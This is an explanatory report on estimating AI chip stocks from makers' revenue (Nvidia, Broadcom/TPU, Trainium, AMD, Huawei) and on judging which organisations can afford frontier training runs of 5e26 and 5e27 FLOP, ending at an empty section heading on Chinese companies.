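# Can AI chip sales show who can afford a frontier training run?

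## What does it take to judge who can afford a training run?

A training run is a continuous effort to train a single AI model. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months, and few organisations can pay for one. Nobody publishes a list of those organisations, and AI developers usually keep the size and price of their runs secret. Outside analysts therefore start with the revenue that chip makers disclose and try to infer who the buyers are.

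### What a training run involves

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and it is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second.

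Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for this arithmetic. Nvidia's data centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known families, and their advantage over ordinary processors is that they carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. One accelerator is still hopelessly slow for a large model. Meta gave an unusually full account of a large run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company trained a model with 405 billion parameters, using 3.8e25 FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros), on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip sustained roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years; 16,384 of them need 67 days if nothing interrupts the work. (Things did interrupt it. Faulty GPUs alone stopped the run 148 times.)

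Developers use so many chips partly for speed and partly because the model does not fit on one. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training has to store further numbers for every parameter. Meta therefore split the model across 128 chips, which together worked through one portion of text. The eight chips in each server shared the arithmetic of each layer, and sixteen servers held successive blocks of layers. For most of the run, 128 of these groups worked in parallel on different portions and combined their corrections after every step, before any of them could start the next. The chips therefore have to be available at the same time, with very fast links between them. Meta's cluster sat in a single data centre building. A developer can spread a run over several sites if it accepts slower connections, but it cannot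 assemble one from chips that are idle at different times.

Developers can also increase training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on chips, data centres and models, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The useful length of a run is limited because chips and training methods improve while it is under way, and a rival who starts later with better ones may finish first. Once runs stop getting longer, further growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

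### Counting chips of different kinds

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is a poor measure of their combined computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

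The number of bits a chip uses to store each number sets its precision. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so an H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and about 989 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's published specifications are twice as high, at 3,958 trillion for 8 bits and 1,979 trillion for 16, because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and that ordinary training does not use. The University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026), a page for users of its computing cluster, states that the values without sparsity are half those in the specifications. An analyst who uses the 8-bit figure of 1,979 trillion for ordinary 16-bit training will therefore overstate the chip's peak speed by a factor of two.

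No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering the data used to train models, records 558 trillion operations a second per H100 on a cluster of 128 chips, which is 56% of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. Meta got 43% with 8,192 chips, 41% with 16,384, and 38% when it trained on very long documents. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but coordinating more chips does tend to lower the speed of each one.

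These quantities together give the number of chips that a run needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

The peak and the utilisation have to refer to the same precision. Meta's 400 trillion operations a second are 41% of the 16-bit peak but 20% of the 8-bit peak that H100e uses. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as far as it understands, the major developers now use that format widely both to train and to run their models. If a developer still trains at 16 bits, an estimate in H100e that uses an 8-bit utilisation will give about half the number of chips the run really takes.

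### Who owns the chips, who uses them, and for what

Training is one of several uses for a fleet of AI chips. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, occupies chips for as long as customers keep sending them. R&D compute covers experiments, data generation, and training itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between R&D and inference in 2025. In 2024, experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute, and final training runs used a smaller share.

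A developer could in principle stop its other work for a few months and use its whole fleet to train one model. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that tying up even half of OpenAI's fleet for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs the same chips to serve its customers and to find out what to train next. He estimated the fleet at around 500,000 chips at the time. The number of chips a company has therefore limits the size of its runs, but the runs it would sensibly make are well below that limit.

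A company also does not need to own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A laboratory inside a large company, meanwhile, may not have access to many of its parent's chips. Google rents out a large share of its accelerators and uses others for its own products, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use only some of them. SpaceX has its own frontier laboratory but rents some of its data centre capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. A list of chip owners would therefore only partly match a list of organisations able to make a large training run.

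Training hardware outlasts the run, so a run costs far less than the chips it uses. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, cost $800 million to acquire. They put the amortised cost of the run, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, at $40 million. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips come onto the market, so a 90-day run on new hardware uses up about 8% of the purchase price. GPT-4's share was lower because its chips were no longer new.

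An organisation with $40 million and no chips could have trained GPT-4 only if somebody had been willing to rent it $800 million worth of hardware. Cottier and colleagues treat the purchase price as the better guide to barriers to entry, and the amortised cost as the better guide to whether training and selling models makes economic sense. Rent lies between the two. Estimates based on public cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as their amortised costs, although large developers negotiate private terms. For frontier runs, those terms often include a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity that may bind the customer even if it doesn't use it. A renter therefore avoids paying the purchase price but still has to convince a cloud company that it will be able to pay for years.

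### From revenue to organisations

The inference from chip sales to possible buyers of a training run has five steps.

1. Chip makers report their revenue. Nvidia, the largest of them, took in $107.6 billion from its data centre business in the quarter to 25 October 2026.
2. Analysts convert revenue into a number of chips. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides the revenue among the products with the help of what the companies disclose about their earnings, and then works with an estimated average price for each product. Added up over the years and converted into H100e, the result is the delivered stock, which stood at more than 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* at the start of 2026.
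3. From the delivered stock they estimate the operational stock, the part that is installed and running. A chip on a pallet trains nothing. It needs a building, a network, cooling and a supply of electricity, and any of these may arrive months after the chip does.
4. They work out what one run needs: the chips from the formula above, and the money from the price of buying or renting those chips for the length of the run.
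5. They look for organisations that have both, meaning access to enough chips at the same time and the funds to pay for them.

The first four steps are mostly arithmetic on uncertain inputs, and better data on prices or construction would improve them. The fifth is harder because it needs a different kind of evidence. Sales totals do not show who bought the chips, on what terms those customers rent them out, or what share of a fleet a developer could spare from inference. For that information, analysts use company accounts, reports of cloud contracts and the electrical capacity of individual data centres. Sales figures alone set an upper limit on the size of a run, since no run can use more chips than exist, but they do not show which developers could come close to that limit.

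Besides being evidence about who can pay for a training run, chip sales might themselves provide the money. Nvidia's net income in the same quarter was $65.3 billion. If a chip maker invests part of such profits in AI developers, and they spend it on its chips, it is helping to finance the runs for which it supplies the hardware. Google is a different case because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and trains frontier models with them. It was the only direct customer for TPUs until 2026, when it began to supply them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

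Nvidia's revenue is money its customers have already spent, so it is fairly direct evidence that those customers, taken together, can pay for a great deal of hardware. That evidence would be just as good if Nvidia gave all its profit to shareholders. Whether any of the profit returns to the customers is a separate question, and the answer depends on what Nvidia does with it.

### Two yardsticks

The size of the largest training run changes over time, so this report measures everything against two fixed sizes. Run A uses 5e26 FLOP, about thirteen times the compute of Meta's Llama 3 model. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. Run B is hypothetical and ten times as large, at 5e27 FLOP. Both last 90 days, close to the 90 to 100 days that leaked data suggest for GPT-4.

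Run A is a reasonable yardstick, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3, the previous model, and from assumptions about how much the company had scaled up since, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Run A is also only the largest known run, and other developers may well have exceeded 5e26 FLOP without publishing enough for an outsider to tell.

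Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At that pace, the tenfold increase from Run A to Run B would take 15 to 20 months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's question for forecasters, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), set a threshold between the two runs, at 1e27 FLOP (twice Run A), with a deadline of June 2027.

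### Why forecasters care

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as dominated by scale, with more compute, power and data consistently leading to better systems. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2028 or 2030 therefore often assume that training runs will keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends past trends to a leading machine in 2030 with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. If no organisation can raise that much money, or if too few chips are available to buy, growth will slow and forecasts that rely on it will need to be revised.

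How many organisations will be able to afford a training run depends on whether the run is a fixed size or the largest of its day. Runs of a fixed size are getting easier to afford. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The largest run is getting harder to afford because its compute has grown much faster than computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the amortised cost of frontier runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they expected the largest to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, within reach of "only the most well-funded organizations".

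## How are chip numbers worked out from sales figures?

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but not the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it converts that revenue into chip numbers for sales from 2022 onwards, and how it estimates the output of makers that disclose less.

### From Data Center revenue to chip revenue

All of Nvidia's mainstream AI chips belong to its Data Center division, which has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. Some of the division's revenue comes from networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect chips to each other. Until the spring of 2026, Nvidia reported networking separately, so an analyst could subtract it to get compute revenue. Compute revenue includes some software and rented cloud capacity, but these made up only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024.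 Epoch AI therefore assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99% of compute revenue.

| Period | Months | Data Center revenue ($ billion) | Of which compute ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Fiscal 2024 | Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters | Feb – Oct 2025 | 131.4 | 111.0 |
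| Fiscal 2026, last quarter | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 62.3 | about 51 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | Feb – Apr 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | May – Jul 2026 | 89.0 | no figure |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | Aug – Oct 2026 | 107.6 | no figure |

The first four rows come from Epoch AI. The compute figure for fiscal 2023 is partly a guess, because no separate networking total was available for 2022 and Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75%. The later rows come from Nvidia's own results, except for one quarter's figure of about $51 billion. That figure is calculated from the next quarter's results, reported in May 2026, when compute revenue grew 18% to $60.4 billion.

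Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers almost the same months as calendar 2024. Treating it as calendar 2025 puts a whole year's chips in the wrong year, which is a large error because Data Center revenue more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters either, so Epoch AI converts them by assuming that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each period. When sales are growing, this assumption places slightly too many chips in the earlier months.

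A fixed deduction for networking would not work, because networking's share of Data Center revenue changes. The table shows it rising from 11% in fiscal 2025 to 20% in the quarter to April 2026, as Nvidia sold more of its chips in large racks that contain a lot of networking equipment.

### Dividing the revenue among chip models

Since 2022 Nvidia has sold four generations of AI chip: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (mainly the B200 and B300) and, from 2026, Rubin. It has also sold special versions (the A800, H800 and H20) in China while US export rules allowed each one. These chips differ several-fold in price and speed, so the same revenue can correspond to very different amounts of computing power.

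Nvidia does not consistently report sales by model, but its managers discuss them when they present the quarterly results, and Epoch AI has collected these remarks. By January 2023, for instance, H100 revenue was "much higher than A100". Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. For the periods between such remarks, Epoch AI estimates each model's share itself. To simplify, it counts the H200 together with the H100 and treats sales of the L40, a less powerful data centre chip, as zero.

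### What a chip costs

The last fairly firm list price for a flagship Nvidia AI product may date from 2020, when a server with eight A100s cost $199,000. Prices since then come from journalists, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia's managers, and they rarely match. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, as saying Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000 after price cuts.

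Part of the disagreement is about what the price includes. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight chips in an H100 server cost $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per chip. If Nvidia sells the complete server, its compute revenue also includes processors, circuit boards and other parts, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips. The effect is probably modest for Hopper, since other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers. One estimate from 2023 put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data centre revenue. If that is right, the extra parts accounted for less than 10% of the total.

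Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72, called NVL72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack with the B200 generation at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that is networking, which Nvidia books separately, and some goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI allows for both and arrives at these ranges for what Nvidia earns per chip:

| Chip | Period | Price range | Middle of the range |
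|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| B200 in racks (GB200) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 in racks (GB300) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

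The middle price is the geometric mean, the square root of the lowest price times the highest. The Hopper price fell less steeply than reports on the H100 alone would suggest, because part of the sales shifted to the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of the H100's 80. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price at its usual profit margin.

### A worked example: fiscal 2025

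Nvidia's AI chip sales in fiscal 2025 were mostly Hopper chips, which makes that year easy to follow. The calculation below is this report's own. It uses Epoch AI's inputs but is simpler than the full model.

1. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of it was hardware, that leaves about $99 billion.
2. Blackwell accounted for about $11 billion and the H20 for about $13 billion. Subtracting both leaves about $75 billion for Hopper chips outside China.
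3. At $28,200 each, $75 billion buys about 2.7 million chips.

The estimate depends most on the price per chip. It would be 3.0 million chips at $25,000 each and just under 2.4 million at $32,000. Errors in dividing sales among chip models affect the total less, because each billion dollars wrongly assigned to Hopper adds only about 35,000 chips.

Estimates of computing power, however, depend heavily on which models were sold. At $12,200 each, $13 billion buys about 1.07 million H20s, close to the million that analysts quoted by Reuters estimated for 2024. But the H20 is deliberately weakened. Figures from the brokerage Bernstein, cited by Epoch AI, imply that it performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's rate. The 1.07 million H20s therefore provide about 160,000 H100e. The same $13 billion spent on Hopper chips would have bought about 460,000.

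### The check against Nvidia's own totals

Analysts can check their estimates against figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU. The usual method counts each package as one GPU, which gives 3 million Blackwell GPUs.

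Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. Its total of 6.84 million is about 2% below the 7 million from the other set of figures, but its Hopper estimate is 8% too high and its Blackwell estimate is 15% too low.

Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, since a company that had sold 4.2 or 4.3 million chips might well say 4 million. It explains the Blackwell gap poorly, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million. The researchers suggest that they may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain both gaps, although they consider Nvidia's remarks on the split fairly specific. Their Blackwell price may also be too high. They used prices for chips in racks, and if Nvidia sold many standalone B200s or the weaker B100, the same revenue would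 correspond to more chips.

Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, which fits Epoch AI's estimates less well. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 a chip, that would mean 5 million chips, a million more than Huang reported. At about $30,000 a chip, it would mean 4.2 million. Some of the $126 billion may have come from other products, such as server parts, software or the L40, whose sales the model ignores. Epoch AI doubts that the L40 alone could explain the gap, because one analyst had forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

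The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had already used Huang's disclosure to raise their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. Higher prices imply fewer chips, so the adjustment moved the estimate towards his total. They describe no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% error there is a better guide to how accurate the model is without one. The Blackwell error also matters more for computing power. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the 460,000 missing Blackwells equal over 900,000 H100e, and the surplus Hoppers offset only 300,000 of that.

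### The other makers

None of the other large makers gives outsiders as much useful information as Nvidia did up to that point. Different information is missing for each maker, so each estimate has to make up for a different gap in the data.

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and orders production. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, which was $12.2 billion in its fiscal 2024. About 65 to 70% of that came from custom accelerators, nearly all of which went to Google or Meta. Meta spent about $987 million, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending from the custom accelerator revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. No equivalent figure exists for 2025, so Epoch AI uses growth in Google's capital expenditure and analysts' estimates to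 put Google's spending at about $12 billion to $13 billion.

They then estimate a chip's price by adding the costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and applying Broadcom's profit margin, which they put at around 60%. A TPUv7 that costs about $5,000 to make would sell for about $12,000. (Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.) The same chip would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, so the number of chips that a given sum buys varies by more than 40% across that range. The split among TPU versions is even less certain, because it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

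The researchers combine these many uncertain inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows the uncertainty. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales, the high end is roughly twice the low end.

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was about 1.8 times too high. It put the number at 2.5 million, based on satellite images of two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic and assumptions about their share of all Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's number, though "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI's count leaves out Trainium3, which Amazon released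 in December 2025 without giving any volumes.

AMD sells its Instinct chips on the open market, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. The company disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate the chips' share of data centre revenue for each quarter, and its estimate for the second quarter ranges from 25% to 40%. AMD's prices also vary a lot between customers. Microsoft reportedly paid around $10,000 per MI300X, while other reports put the chip's price as high as $15,000.

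Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead chooses among other analysts' published estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, close to SemiAnalysis's figure, because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail. The chips' speed is also uncertain. Published specifications for the 910B, the older of the two main models, range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

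Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is the smallest maker in the database, but its unit sales are the best documented because it gives the number in its annual report. It sold 117,436 units in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 to its main AI chip.

### Nvidia's results in 2026

Nvidia's revenue has kept growing since Huang gave his totals, but it has become harder to convert into chip numbers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from its Data Center business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the new Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

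An outsider could still do the whole calculation for the same quarter of 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives compute revenue of $43.0 billion and networking revenue of $8.2 billion. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors puts Hopper revenue at about $2 billion and H20 revenue at about $50 million. Subtracting these from compute revenue, along with 3% for software and cloud services, leaves almost $40 billion for Blackwell. Two thirds of Blackwell revenue came from the B300, so the prices above give roughly 970,000 chips for the quarter.

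The first step of that calculation can no longer be done from Nvidia's headline results. In May 2026 the company replaced its separate sales figures for compute and networking with two new categories. Hyperscale covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE covers AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Nvidia last gave the old figures for the quarter to April, and its release for the July quarter leaves them out. For the October quarter, Tom's Hardware reports $60.1 billion from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from ACIE. The article also gives $106 billion for a segment named "Compute & Networking", but that is a separate accounting category that combines compute with networking, so it can't be used to separate them. The new categories are more useful for identifying who buys the chips than for estimating how many are sold.

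Like AMD, Nvidia now reports AI chip revenue only as part of a larger total. If networking still made up 20% of Data Center revenue in October, compute came to about $86 billion. But networking had been growing faster than compute, and if its share were 25%, compute would be about $81 billion. Other products are mixed in too. Nvidia now sells its Vera processors separately as well as in racks, and in August it announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, an inference-only accelerator. Nvidia gave no revenue for either.

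Counting Rubin chips is harder still because they have no confirmed price. According to 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a Rubin GPU costs about $55,000 and a full rack about $9.1 million. The GPU figure excludes its fast memory, which is listed separately. With memory, each chip costs about $70,000, so an analyst who divided chip sales by $55,000 would count 27% too many chips.

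Bernstein also priced that memory at about $53 a gigabyte, the price it expected in 2027, rather than the $16.60 it cost at the time. A rack has 20.7 terabytes of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*, so this assumption alone adds about $750,000. The first racks may well have been cheaper. Analysts cited in MPAK's *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (2026) put the price of a Rubin rack at $6 million to $9 million, compared with about $4 million for a rack of B300s.

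Each Rubin rack contains 72 GPUs. At $6 million to $9.1 million a rack, $20 billion would buy 2,200 to 3,300 racks, or 160,000 to 240,000 chips. The true number could be higher, because these prices include storage, cooling and other parts that a customer may buy from someone else.

We can make a similar guess for Blackwell chips. Excluding Rubin, Nvidia's Data Center revenue was about $88 billion. If 20 to 25% of that came from networking and the rest from Blackwell chips at $38,000 to $49,000 each, Nvidia sold between 1.3 and 1.8 million of them. Sales of separate processors and inference accelerators would lower the figure.

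Rack forecasts offer a partly independent comparison. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, expects 67,000 Blackwell racks and 6,000 Rubin racks in 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX verso il primato tra i clienti NVIDIA Vera Rubin nel 2027*. At 72 chips a rack, that makes 4.8 million Blackwell chips (an average of 1.2 million a quarter) and 430,000 Rubin chips over the year. Nvidia's sales rose from quarter to quarter, so we would expect the October quarter to be above average. The forecast therefore supports the rough size of the estimate but can't narrow the range much.

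Analysts will soon also need to revise the prices they use. Nvidia's costs have risen, and the company has absorbed the increase on existing orders, so it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia plans new prices for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, but has not disclosed the size of the changes or which products they will affect. If Nvidia raises its prices and analysts keep using 2026 prices, they will mistake revenue from the higher prices for sales of additional chips.

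## How much AI computing power exists, and who owns and uses it?

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer TPUs are faster. Across all the makers Epoch AI tracks, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 was new, it grew about sixfold.

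These shipments add to a delivered stock that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock had about tripled within a year. (The January figure of more than 15 million probably left out the last months of 2025, since the later estimate for the end of September 2025 is about 16 million.) At the end of 2025, makers were delivering 4 million to 4.5 million H100e a quarter. If deliveries kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock stood at roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The true figure may be lower, because Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in volume.

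Epoch AI's total leaves out the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. It also leaves out hardware that Nvidia has made but not yet sold or delivered. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

H100e also measures training capacity better than inference capacity, because training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while inference depends more on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

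Epoch AI also does not subtract the chips that owners have retired, but this hardly matters while sales grow this fast. Of the 20 million H100e, about 13 million date from 2025. That year added 2.7 times as much capacity as 2024, so about 5 million date from 2024 and less than 2 million from earlier years. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the stock would have shrunk by less than a tenth. Retirements would matter more if sales levelled off, because older chips would then make up a larger part of the total.

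### From delivered chips to running chips

Chips are usually first used weeks or months after delivery. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker that must then assemble the machines and ship them to a cloud company to install. Detailed data on these delays is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes they last between half a quarter and two quarters.

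The operational stock at any date is then the total that makers had delivered one lag earlier. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those delivered by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, they were those delivered by the end of June, about 12 million. Each extra quarter of delay lowers the total by about 4 million H100e because so much of the stock is recent.

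CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, provides some of the best evidence on the length of the lag. In early 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI points out that CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and that buying the chips for it a full quarter early would have left billions of dollars of hardware in storage. CoreWeave's figures start when the hardware reaches its data centres, so they exclude any time the chips spend at the server maker.

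Technical faults can delay the use of a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 racks had to wait months to use them, even after delivery, because the racks overheated. Such problems should eventually reduce sales, since companies that can't install their chips have little reason to keep ordering more. Epoch AI therefore treats healthy sales as a sign that there was no severe recent bottleneck. This inference is reasonable, but sales may stay healthy for a while after a problem begins because customers may buy ahead to secure their supply.

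Using one lag for every chip can also make the operational stock look too small. Suppose that two thirds of all chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into use immediately. A one-year lag for every chip would put the operational stock in December 2025 at about 6.7 million H100e, the total delivered by December 2024. The true figure would be about 11 million, which is a third of the 20 million delivered by December 2025 plus two thirds of the 6.7 million.

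### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, own most AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, their combined share was 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

| Owner | Chips at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | 14.2 | 71% |
| – Google alone | 5.0 | 25% |
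| – Meta alone | 2.3 | 12% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.16 | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 | 16% |

The totals for the hyperscalers and for everyone else are calculated from the 71% share and the 20 million figure. The Chinese figure comes from the New York Times, through the newsletter *Weekly*, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

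To estimate how Nvidia's chips are divided among buyers, Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors. In most quarters of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its Data Center revenue to large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much individual companies buy, mostly for 2024. Epoch AI adjusts these estimates until they fit Nvidia's totals and each buyer's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on lasting assets such as chips and buildings.

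Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's Data Center revenue, for example, from the analysts' figure of about 11% to about 13%. If the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex than the year before, which is hard to believe when AI was driving that capex up quickly. Epoch AI put Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7 to 8%. The hyperscalers also pay less than other customers, probably by 5 to 10%, so they get about 3 to 6% more chips for their money than the average price implies.

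The five own around 60% of Nvidia's computing power. Their share of the world total is higher because Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. TPUs make up about 3.7 million of Google's 5.0 million H100e, so Google's lead depends on TPU figures, which are hard to estimate. In January 2026, after advice from industry experts, Epoch AI assumed that Google had moved to newer TPUs earlier than it had previously thought. That change and lower profit margins for Broadcom raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, but raised the number of chips by only 5%.

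Much of the rest belongs to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Some neoclouds work on what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote to give their countries their own computing power. Sovereign AI projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100 equivalents for training in September 2025.

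### Chinese companies and smuggled chips

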